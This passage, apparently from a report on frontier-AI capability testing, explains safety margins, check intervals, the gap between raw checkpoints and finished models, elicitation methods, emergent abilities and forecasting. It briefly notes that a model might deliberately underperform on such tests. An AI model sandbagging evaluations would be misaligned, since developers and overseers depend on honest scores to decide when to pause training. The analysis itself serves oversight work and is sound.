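A checkpoint just under *A* can therefore lead to a model just under *A × i × t × p*. The warning is sure to come in time only if

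*D ÷ A ≥ i × t × p*

If the test also understates what the checkpoint itself can do, the right side needs one more factor for that error.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 20. If checks come at every fourfold increase in computation and a two-week test begins on day 48, *t* is about 1.3. The margin must then be at least 4 × 1.3 × 5 = 26, or 104 at the upper estimate. Checking at every doubling instead cuts these figures to 13 and 52. Even 13 is more than twice Anthropic's old buffer of 6x.

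The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because it planned to include some fine-tuning in its checks. Any gain that testers reproduce in a check raises the score they compare with the alarm, so *p* should include only the gains they fail to reproduce. If the testers could reproduce all later post-training in advance, *p* would be 1, and doubling checks with a two-week test would need a margin of only 2.6. Better elicitation can therefore reduce the margin far more than more frequent checks can. But a developer can't fully reproduce methods that nobody has invented yet, so Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators who set legal thresholds in training computation could add a buffer of about a factor of ten for future post-training.

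### What a calendar interval allows

A developer could instead schedule checks by date, which would avoid measuring effective compute. To choose the interval, it would need to know how fast capability grows over time.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and records which ones a model completes. A curve fitted to the results shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, measured by how long they take people. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

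METR (2026) estimated that this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, in three months and by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six. Anthropic's change from quarterly to half-yearly tests therefore raised the growth it should expect between tests from about 70 percent to about 180 percent.

This trend runs across finished models from many companies, and a single model in training can improve much faster. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the time horizon fairly well. Together, their two fits imply that the horizon grows roughly as effective compute to the power 0.62, so a fourfold increase in effective compute makes it about 2.4 times as long. In the example run, effective compute rises tenfold between day 12 and day 120. If the same relation held within a run, the horizon would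 grow about fourfold in those 108 days, while the trend across models would give less than a doubling. The relation comes from finished models, so applying it to checkpoints is a rough guess, but it suggests that an interval that is safe between releases could be too long between checks during a run.

The trend can also change. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress and found that their method took two to three months to detect it under realistic conditions, by which time a quarterly interval would be nearly over. At the faster pace, the horizon would double every two months, growing by a factor of 2.8 in three months and 8 in six. The method also gave false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. The signal is therefore too slow and unreliable for a developer to safely wait for it before shortening the intervals between checks.

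### When the tests run out of room

A developer needs tests hard enough to distinguish a model near the limit from one well beyond it to know how much margin is left. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set are that long, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

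The trouble had begun with slightly weaker models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates with their 95 percent confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had an estimated horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The upper end of the second interval is more than 11 times the lower, which amounts to about 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, so a developer that relied on this measure could not tell whether it had a year left or no time at all.

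The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR moved to its current set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, equal to two and a half months of progress, although the model was the same.

Whether a test's ceiling makes it useless depends on where the alarm is set. A result of "at least 16 hours" is enough to trigger an alarm at 8 hours, but it cannot show that a model is still below an alarm at 40. Since the alarm must be well below the danger level, a developer needs its most precise tests around the alarm and can do without tasks as hard as those at the danger level. The ceiling becomes a problem once a model has passed the alarm, because the developer then adds safeguards and continues towards the next threshold, for which the old tasks are too short.

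METR also reports the horizon at 80 percent reliability, which is always much shorter and so takes longer to reach the limit of what the test tasks can measure. For Opus 4.6 it was about 70 minutes. This figure is useful for deciding what work to give a model without review. For a danger such as a cyberattack, where an attacker can try again after a failure, the 50 percent figure may be more relevant, though even that may be more reliability than an attacker needs.

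When Metavert read METR's public data on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. A newer estimate covers a narrower skill. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at tasks that the OpenAI model must do without first reasoning in writing, and gives a 50 percent horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is so wide because Astra came close to the limit of what this set of tasks can measure, too. The same team had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The whole of the new range is above that.

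### Testing more often as the risk rises

In *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) proposed running automatic tests at exponentially shorter intervals once training had used 10²² operations, a thousandth of the amount at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A sudden jump in the results would automatically stop the run. Developers would try new methods in a small run to see how much they improved the model before using them at full scale. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues limit what a small run can reveal, but it would catch many improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale.

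Shorter intervals would correct the pattern in the example, where the longest gap comes late in the run, but each further reduction helps less. Over a tenfold run, a fourfold rule needs one check, a doubling rule three, a 1.4x interval six, and a 1.2x interval about thirteen. Going from three checks to forty would still reduce the margin by less than a factor of two, because *i* can never fall below 1 and more frequent checks don't affect *p*.

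More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during the run is 14 percent with three checks and 49 percent with thirteen. Under Hillebrandt's rule, each false alarm would halt the run. He suggested statistical corrections for repeated testing, which would reduce false alarms but also make a real jump easier to miss, because they set a stricter standard for what counts as one.

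Developers can test more often if each test is light. In the example, a thorough 30-day test at the fourfold mark gives an *i × t* of 6.5, while a five-day test at each doubling gives at most 2.4. The light tests are better unless the factor by which they understate the model's capabilities is more than about 2.7 times the factor for the thorough tests. AISI calls it an open question how far light tests can replace deeper ones, so a developer would have to run both on some of the same checkpoints to find out.

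The margin formula also suggests a better trigger for checks than the amount of computation, namely the model's distance from the danger level. If the latest check places the model at level *S*, training can safely continue until the next check only if *i* is no greater than *D ÷ (S × t × p)*. If *t* is 1.3 and *p* is 5, a model at 1/52 of the danger level can grow eightfold before the next check, and a model at 1/13 can only double. At 1/6.5, the model cannot safely grow at all, so the developer must pause training before it tests again. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a loose version of this idea, allowing an interval shorter than 4x for a model just below a threshold. A rule based on distance requires fewer checks while a model is far from dangerous and more as it gets closer. But it depends on knowing *S* and *D* on the same scale, and METR's wide confidence intervals show how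 poorly developers may know *S* for their strongest models.

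## How far is a raw checkpoint from the finished model?

A raw checkpoint is a model tested just as the training run saved it. How far it falls short of the finished model depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions, a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining may score almost as well as a model that finished its run at the same point, but it may solve only half as many maths problems. On multi-step tasks that require a computer, OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded 5 percent of the time straight after pretraining and 30 percent after post-training. A low score on a raw checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be harmless.

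### What a raw checkpoint lacks

A model in pretraining learns to continue text. If a tester types an exam question, the checkpoint may answer it or write more exam questions, since both continuations are common in its training data. It has not learned to treat the text as a request, or to write commands in the format that a software tool needs. It fails many tasks because it never attempts them.

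The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also holds down a raw checkpoint's score. Developers keep it high for much of the run so that the model learns quickly, but large steps also keep the weights from settling on their best values. When developers lower the rate near the end, the error in predicting text drops sharply. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found this drop in small models, whose scores also rose on some benchmarks but not all. Under an older schedule, in which the rate falls gradually throughout the run, a mid-run checkpoint is still weaker than the model that the same amount of training could have produced.

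Developers may also save their best data for the end. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on an open model with 120 billion parameters, describes a pretraining run of 25 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Nvidia switched to mostly high-quality sources after 80 percent of the run, just as the learning rate began to fall. Throughout the run, the model trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Nvidia then trained it on passages of about a million tokens. A checkpoint from before this last stage would probably struggle with long tasks, even though the stage used only 0.2 percent as many tokens as the main run.

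A raw checkpoint also lacks post-training, tools such as a web browser, and scaffolding (software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out its commands and returns the results to it).

### Ways to narrow the gap

The cheapest method is to prompt with examples. The tester puts a few solved problems before the real one, so that the natural continuation is another solution. This needs no training, but in the cases *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* examined, the longer prompts made each answer 5 to 50 times as expensive.

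A developer can get closer to the finished model by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint on examples of following instructions and using tools. This typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation. The developer has to repeat the fine-tuning at the next check, but *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) suggests a shortcut. The developer can subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, then add the difference to another checkpoint of the same model. With OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose checkpoints are public, this gave a better starting point for further fine-tuning on maths than the bare checkpoint did.

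If the fine-tuning examples teach the model to decline harmful requests, testers can mistake a refusal for inability. They therefore want a version trained not to refuse, sometimes called a helpful-only model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, note that developers may teach helpfulness and refusal together, in which case they have to build this version specially. This is easier with a mid-run checkpoint, because nobody has trained it to refuse yet and the developer can leave refusals out of the fine-tune. The main drawback is weaker security, since a thief who took this version would have no safeguards to remove.

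The developer can recover the late gain from lowering the learning rate by running a cool-down on a branch. It copies the checkpoint, lowers the rate on the copy to near zero over a short stretch of training, and tests the result. The main run continues from the original at the high rate. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* found that, in small models, the benefit levelled off when the cool-down made up about 20 percent of all steps, and that 5 percent was nearly enough in one long run. For a checkpoint saved on day 48 of a run, a cool-down on the same number of chips would take about 12 days at 20 percent or 2.5 days at 5 percent. Nvidia estimated that four such branches could use about 16 percent of the computation for a pretraining run like its own.

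Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints, called merging, gives some of the same benefit for almost nothing. *WSM* (2025) explains why. Let *w₀* be a checkpoint, let *g₁*, *g₂* and *g₃* be the changes that the next three stretches of training make to it, and let *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* be the checkpoints after each stretch. Then:

*(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ÷ 3 = w₀ + g₁ + ⅔g₂ + ⅓g₃*

The latest changes count least, as they would if the developer had been lowering the learning rate. The match is only approximate, because a lower rate would also have altered the later changes themselves.

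In Nvidia's run, the best merged checkpoint scored 2 to 4 points higher than the raw one, averaged across 12 benchmarks, while the learning rate stayed constant. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that merging can match a cooled-down model at any point in training. But *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* found that merging fell short of a real cool-down, and Nvidia found that it could beat a short cool-down but not a long one. A developer could merge checkpoints at every check and run a real cool-down only when a result comes close to the alarm threshold.

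Testers can also measure the checkpoint's loss on expert text, such as virology papers, without giving it tasks. Loss measures how poorly the checkpoint predicts each next word, so the test requires neither instruction-following nor extra training. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on tasks, even after fine-tuning. However, loss also falls during a cool-down, so this measure still understates how capable a mid-run checkpoint could become. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) adds that a lower loss does not necessarily mean better answers after post-training.

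### How large is the gap?

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring improvements made after training by their "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training computation a model would need to perform as well without the improvement. For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

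Most of the methods in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* repeats the range of 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler cite, which makes 20 sound like a ceiling. It was not one. Many of the estimates were only lower bounds, and several were far higher:

- Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, then taking the most common of many answers, gained more than 2,000 on two maths benchmarks.
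- InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gained more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tasks, and nothing on many more.

A margin that allows for a factor of 20 therefore doesn't cover the worst case. These figures are also old and rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' published results, ran no experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate.

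METR (2024) measured the gap on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or setting up a simple website. The raw GPT-4 succeeded on about 5 percent of them, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent with the same basic scaffolding. METR got about as large an improvement by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's own improvements, including better tools and a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step, raised the score to only 38 percent, a further gain that was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the first competent round of fine-tuning, which is encouraging for anyone who has to test checkpoints quickly.

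The raw score was probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two improving the prompts for that model. METR also selected some tasks that it knew a similar model could sometimes do, which may have exaggerated the differences between versions.

Qi and colleagues' experiment was closer to what a developer faces in the middle of a run. They trained one small model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They then took checkpoints at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion tokens, and gave all four models the same short fine-tune. The maths scores are the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 16 tries.

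| Model | Multiple choice | Easiest maths problems | Next level of maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run, 20 billion tokens | 46.4 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| Mid-run checkpoint, 20 billion tokens | 46.1 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| Complete run, 40 billion tokens | 49.4 | 18.0 | 14.9 |
| Mid-run checkpoint, 40 billion tokens | 49.1 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

The checkpoints scored about a third of a point below the finished models on multiple choice, but solved only 52 to 84 percent as many maths problems. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested multiple choice for a quick first test. In this experiment, such a test would have measured the checkpoints' knowledge well but missed most of the difference in what they could do.

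The checkpoint with twice as much training also did worse at maths than the earlier one. The models were tiny by current standards and their scores were low, so this may be chance. But a developer who watched only these maths scores would have thought the ability was fading, when it just hadn't shown up in the scores yet.

Even a good fine-tune of a raw checkpoint can miss abilities that later training will add. In another of Qi and colleagues' experiments, a model with one billion parameters scored 6 percent on school maths problems after a standard fine-tune. When the researchers first trained it on another 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, it scored 21 percent after the same fine-tune. The extra stage was almost a third as long as the original pretraining, so repeating it at every check would take a tester a lot of compute.

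### What happens when researchers fine-tune one checkpoint after another?

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a series of checkpoints from the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter OpenLLaMA models on a knowledge test and on school maths problems. The early checkpoints did no better than chance when they were only prompted with examples. With fine-tuning, checkpoints from earlier in the run began to succeed, and more fine-tuning data moved the first success earlier still. Testers who relied on prompting would have noticed these abilities too late.

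Later checkpoints may not always gain more from the same post-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) tested this with three open models, OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber-7B, adjusting the fine-tuning separately for each checkpoint. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, pretraining beyond a certain point made fine-tuning work less well, because the models became more sensitive to changes in their weights and forgot more of what they knew. An older checkpoint could therefore be more useful to a thief than a newer one, so a reassuring test of the latest weights does not show that all earlier stored copies are safe.

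Few developers publish intermediate checkpoints, as *Amuro and Char* (2024) points out, so these experiments used small models. The gap also varies between models. RedPajama-INCITE, another open model with public checkpoints, improved so little with fine-tuning that the study used OLMo for its main analysis instead.

### Which failures should count?

Elicitation guidelines from METR (2024) ask testers to do at least some fine-tuning for instructions, tool use and acting as an agent. The model should also be able to reason in steps, use a command line and manage tasks that are too long for it to read at once. METR then divides the failures that remain into three kinds:

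- Spurious failures have an easy and general fix. Examples are refusals, badly formatted commands, and giving up with plenty of budget left. Testers should repair these and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to overcome these on practice tasks, but may let them stand in the final test.
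- Tradeoffs are failures that testers could fix for one task at the risk of causing trouble in another. An agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget. Testers can repair these failures during the test or try to train them away beforehand.

At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to do so. METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

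These rules would be hard to apply to a raw checkpoint, because so many of its failures are spurious. Counting them all as successes would set off the alarm for almost any model, while counting them as real failures might mean it never went off. Testers therefore need to do the initial fine-tune before they can tell the kinds of failure apart.

Developers have differed in how much they test models with safety measures removed or reduced. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports on finished models up to early 2025. OpenAI compared versions of its o1 model with and without safety measures. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models for help with weapons, but did not define how low. Google reported dangerous-capability tests only for the safety-trained version of Gemini 1.5, and Meta described some tests of Llama 3.1 as having no guardrails even though the model still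 refused requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no details of such tests.

Outside evaluators mostly had access only to the safety-trained versions. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators testing for misuse may need to be able to fine-tune a model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Anthropic's 2023 policy used some fine-tuning and a sixfold buffer to account for the gap between a checkpoint and the finished model, but the company dropped the buffer a year later.

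### High scores and low scores

If a raw checkpoint succeeds at a dangerous task, it already has the ability, and post-training and tools will probably make that ability easier to use. If the checkpoint fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought the ability out.

Better elicitation helps mainly by making low scores more informative, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 10 percent of checkpoints at some stage of training would become dangerous after ordinary post-training. A test of the raw weights gives a high score to 20 percent of these and to 1 percent of the harmless ones. A high score then raises the probability of danger from 10 to 69 percent, but a low score reduces it only to 8 percent. If the developer instead fine-tunes each checkpoint and adds tools before testing, suppose that the test detects 90 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and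 wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. A low score then reduces the probability to about 1 percent.

High scores can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answers in its training data or the task may be a poor stand-in for the real danger. METR advises developers to filter solutions out of the training data and to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a high score. This burden of proof is sensible because a developer in the middle of an expensive run has a strong incentive to dismiss a worrying result.

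A checkpoint's low score deserves more weight once someone has set an upper limit on how much more capable the finished model could be, for instance by showing that a strong fine-tune, a cool-down and good tools together add little. That limit would also have to account for deliberate underperformance by the model, which none of these methods rules out.

### Would a fixed allowance solve this?

A developer could skip much of this work by assuming a standard gain, for instance that later improvements will be worth 20 times the training computation. It would then stop training whenever a checkpoint came within a factor of 20 of the danger level. This rule is simple, outsiders can check it, and it is far better than taking a raw score at face value. For a checkpoint a thousand times below the danger level, even an allowance of 100 leaves a tenfold margin.

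Closer to the danger level, the size of the allowance becomes decisive, and no single number fits every task or every stage of a run. In the InstructGPT figures, the same fine-tune produced anything from no gain to a several-thousandfold gain, depending on the task. In Nvidia's run, the advantage of merged checkpoints nearly vanished as the learning rate fell, so an allowance that included this gain would be too large by the end.

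A more basic difficulty is that the allowance has to start from a measured level. Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a compute-equivalent gain for some agent tasks because the bare model could not do them at all. If a checkpoint scores zero on a hacking test, multiplying by 20 still gives zero. The tester has to find an easier task where the checkpoint scores above zero, or express the checkpoint's level in training computation and estimate how much the dangerous ability needs.

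Capability gains can also come after the check. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a developer probably cannot imitate everything the whole research community might do with openly released weights. The same is true of stolen weights. Redwood Research suggests forecasting these improvements and tracking them by repeating the elicitation as methods advance.

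METR's example protocol (2024) adjusts the allowance to the decision being made. The developer measures the model with good elicitation, then adds an estimate of what the model will gain from the next step, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute or some months of further elicitation. METR would not defend a general formula, but it offered one deliberately cautious rule. If a model's time horizon was below one hour on the protocol's own scale, a further fourfold increase in effective compute was unlikely to bring more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe from autonomous AI. METR has since estimated time horizons of many hours for finished frontier models, so a developer could now use this rule to clear only an early checkpoint of a frontier run.

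A developer could base its allowance on its own record by running its current checks on stored mid-training checkpoints of its last model and comparing the results with what the finished model turned out to do. The largest shortfall on each kind of task, plus a margin for newer methods, would be a more defensible allowance than a factor taken from a 2023 survey. It would still rest on a handful of past models, and the next model may be trained differently.

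## Do dangerous capabilities appear suddenly, or can early checkpoints predict them?

Some abilities appear suddenly during training, but many reported jumps come from how researchers scored their tests. A finer measure, such as success at each step of a task, often shows progress before the final score improves. Researchers have also used weaker models to predict when an ordinary benchmark score would start to rise. In the best case, those models had about a quarter of the training computation that the ability needed. Researchers have not yet shown that this works for a dangerous capability.

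A safety margin gives warning only if models show some sign of a dangerous ability before they reach the danger level. If a model could go from no sign of the ability to dangerous competence between two checks, the developer could not choose a score that would trigger a warning in time.

### Jumps from one model to the next

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose well above it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple sums such as three-digit addition over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until a model trained with about 2 × 10²² operations scored far above chance. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations to make the same jump, so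 a developer could not simply have applied the figure from one family to the other.

Flat scores can also mislead experts. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design was the problem and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and only about eight times as much training computation.

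These comparisons may make the jumps look steeper than they were, because the models were far apart in size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. That gap is at least thirtyfold, which leaves room for two checks if developers test at every fourfold increase in training compute, or four if they test at every doubling. To learn whether those checks would have found partial progress, researchers have to follow a single model through training rather than compare finished models.

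### Jumps within a single run

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) did this with 34 language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They were studying induction heads, small mechanisms inside a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a passage mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely to come next.

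The researchers measured how well each model used earlier text by comparing its error on the 500th token of a passage with its error on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this skill appeared in a short period early in training, as the induction heads formed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place that period between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The model's overall loss showed only a small bump.

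Olsson and colleagues then altered the models so that induction heads could form more easily. The jump came earlier, and it also appeared in single-layer models, which otherwise never gained the skill. This is good evidence that the heads caused the jump in small models, but the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

Grokking is a more dramatic example. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny model on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12 on a clock. They trained it on half of the possible equations and tested it on the rest. The model got the training equations almost perfectly right within 1,000 steps, apparently by memorising them. It showed very little skill on the others until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to master them.

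Grokking is weaker evidence about frontier models than it looks. Power and colleagues saw it when training data was scarce, and with more data the training and test scores tended to rise together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic tasks, so it seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the training. Barez and colleagues add that no study has shown that the numbers carry over to large-scale pretraining. The rise was also slow in the sense that it took up to a tenfold increase in training steps, so a developer that tested at every doubling would have caught it partway.

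### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. The chance of completing the whole task is

*pⁿ*

For a task with ten steps, this gives the following results.

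| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | About 3,070 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 105 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 4 |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.95, the failure rate per step halves each time, which is steady progress. Success at the whole task rises from 0.11 to 0.35 to 0.60. In the top row of the table, where the model gets half the steps right, a tester who made 100 attempts would probably see no successes and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

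Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranked the correct option first.

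Schaeffer suggested that the finding could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable new abilities, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The paper makes a narrower claim, that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis. It explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

Later work supports the more careful version. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and a Chinese exam, measuring both accuracy and the probability the model gave to the right answer. Both measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Snell and colleagues also found a clear turning point with a probability-based measure on MMLU and a test of common sense.

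*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a particularly clear case of a sudden gain in ability. A small model had to use the examples in its prompt to pick the right label for an item. It first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, then its loss suddenly fell to almost zero. Loss gives partial credit, so strict scoring cannot explain the drop.

Averages over many training runs can even hide jumps. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with a given ability and one without. The average may rise gently as models grow, even if each run either gains the ability or doesn't. A developer who trains a frontier model only once cannot count on that run to follow the average.

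Scoring therefore probably explains most of the early list of emergent abilities, but it doesn't explain all of them.

### Why an attack can still jump

Even if scoring explained every jump, a dangerous ability could still arrive suddenly in practice, because many attacks are all-or-nothing too. An intruder who finds a flaw in a network but cannot get past the login has not broken in, and someone who almost makes a pathogen cannot infect anyone with it. If an attack needs ten steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 0.8 to 0.95 makes the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed. Counting completed steps would show smoother progress, but it would not make the increase in risk any smaller.

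The smoother chart can give the developer an earlier warning. A developer that measures each step can raise the alarm when the model gets half of them right, long before it completes an attack. This is a good reason to build tests with partial credit, but an average over the steps can be misleading. Suppose a model succeeds 99 percent of the time at each of nine steps and 5 percent of the time at the tenth. Its average is about 90 percent, but it completes the whole task less than 5 percent of the time. If its success rate on the hard step then improves to 90 percent, the average rises only to 98 percent, while success at the whole task rises to 82 percent. Testers therefore need to watch the weakest step, which they can do only if they know in advance which steps the attack requires.

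The danger also depends on whether the attacker can retry failed steps. If an attacker can notice a failed step and repeat it once, a success rate of 0.8 per step becomes 0.96, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 0.11 to 0.66. A test that gives the model one uninterrupted attempt could badly understate the danger from a model with a patient person helping it. But some attacks allow no second try because the first failure alerts the defenders.

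### From computation to loss to test score

Developers usually forecast a model's abilities in two steps. First, they train several small models, fit a curve relating loss to the amount of training computation, and extend it to the size they want. Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Then they predict test scores from the loss, using models that already have some success at the test.

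The curve from computation to loss depends on the training recipe, so a developer that changes the data or the model's design may need a new curve. Changing the data can also make training losses impossible to compare directly. Snell and colleagues studied two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training data. Because each series had learned to predict different text, the researchers had to measure both series' losses on a third set of text. The curves also cover only pretraining. Heim and Koessler point out that existing scaling laws describe performance as a function of pretraining computation, so they give no basis for adding in the computation from later stages. Predicting gains from reinforcement learning is a separate problem.

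Predicting test scores from loss is even less reliable. If every available model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Total loss may also fail to reveal the ability that matters. Barez and colleagues describe one proposed explanation, in which a model learns many small skills, each fairly abruptly. It learns the skills that are common in the training data first, so the total loss still falls smoothly. If this is right, a model could learn a dangerous skill that rarely appears in the data with almost no effect on the loss.

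OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, published in 2023, show that the method can work well when there is a trend to extend. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI predicted performance on some tasks from models trained with 1,000 times less computation. But the smaller models already succeeded at those tasks some of the time. The method would not have helped predict an ability that every smaller model lacked.

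### Using fine-tuning to see further ahead

Snell and colleagues studied that harder case. They had found that fine-tuning on more data makes an ability appear in weaker checkpoints, so they measured how much later the ability appeared as they reduced the data. They then extended this trend to almost no data to predict when a model could do the task with only a few examples in its prompt.

They modelled each test score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

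*score = a × max(E − loss, 0) + b*

Here *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is how fast the score improves, and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. They found that *E* depended on the number of fine-tuning examples, *d*, roughly as follows:

*E = k × (log d)^α + c*

The constants *k*, *α* and *c* come from fitting the formula to the results. Setting *d* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted starting point for a model without fine-tuning.

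The researchers fitted the formula using checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that did little better than guessing when they only prompted it. They compared the formula's predictions with what happened in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured loss in nats and counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true starting point, as all four did.

To test how far ahead the method could predict, the researchers removed the most capable checkpoints. The method could then predict ahead by a factor of 4.3 in computation on MMLU and 3.9 on school maths problems, but only 2.3 on judging grammar and 1.9 on common-sense questions. When they used still weaker checkpoints, the predictions failed, sometimes by a wide margin. One prediction on school maths failed, probably because of noise, even though the method worked with both a weaker and a stronger set of checkpoints.

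The claim of a fourfold reach is therefore accurate for the two best cases. That reach is barely enough for a developer that tests at every fourfold increase, because the model keeps growing while the next test runs. The common-sense result would not even cover the gap between two checks if the developer tested at every doubling.

An error of 0.1 nats may also be larger than it sounds. Elsewhere in the paper, Snell and colleagues equated 0.15 nats with the gap between a 70-billion-parameter model and one of about 325 billion parameters. If loss falls by the same amount each time model size doubles, 0.1 nats at that scale corresponds to about a 2.8-fold difference in model size. The factor may be smaller for the small models in the main experiment, but a "successful" forecast could still be wrong by about one interval between checks.

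That second experiment came closer to the abilities that worry developers. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's three open LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Without fine-tuning, even the largest solved only 0.16 percent of them. They forecast that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

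Using the method on a dangerous ability would create problems that using it on maths doesn't. The developer would need examples of the dangerous task, often a few hundred, and would have to train copies of its model to do the task, then protect each copy. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and a model that carries out a cyberattack is such an agent.

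### What newer studies have forecast

By late 2026, researchers had forecast several kinds of safety-relevant behaviour, but the survey by Barez and colleagues still cites the fourfold result on new capabilities. The other forecasts it describes concern different questions.

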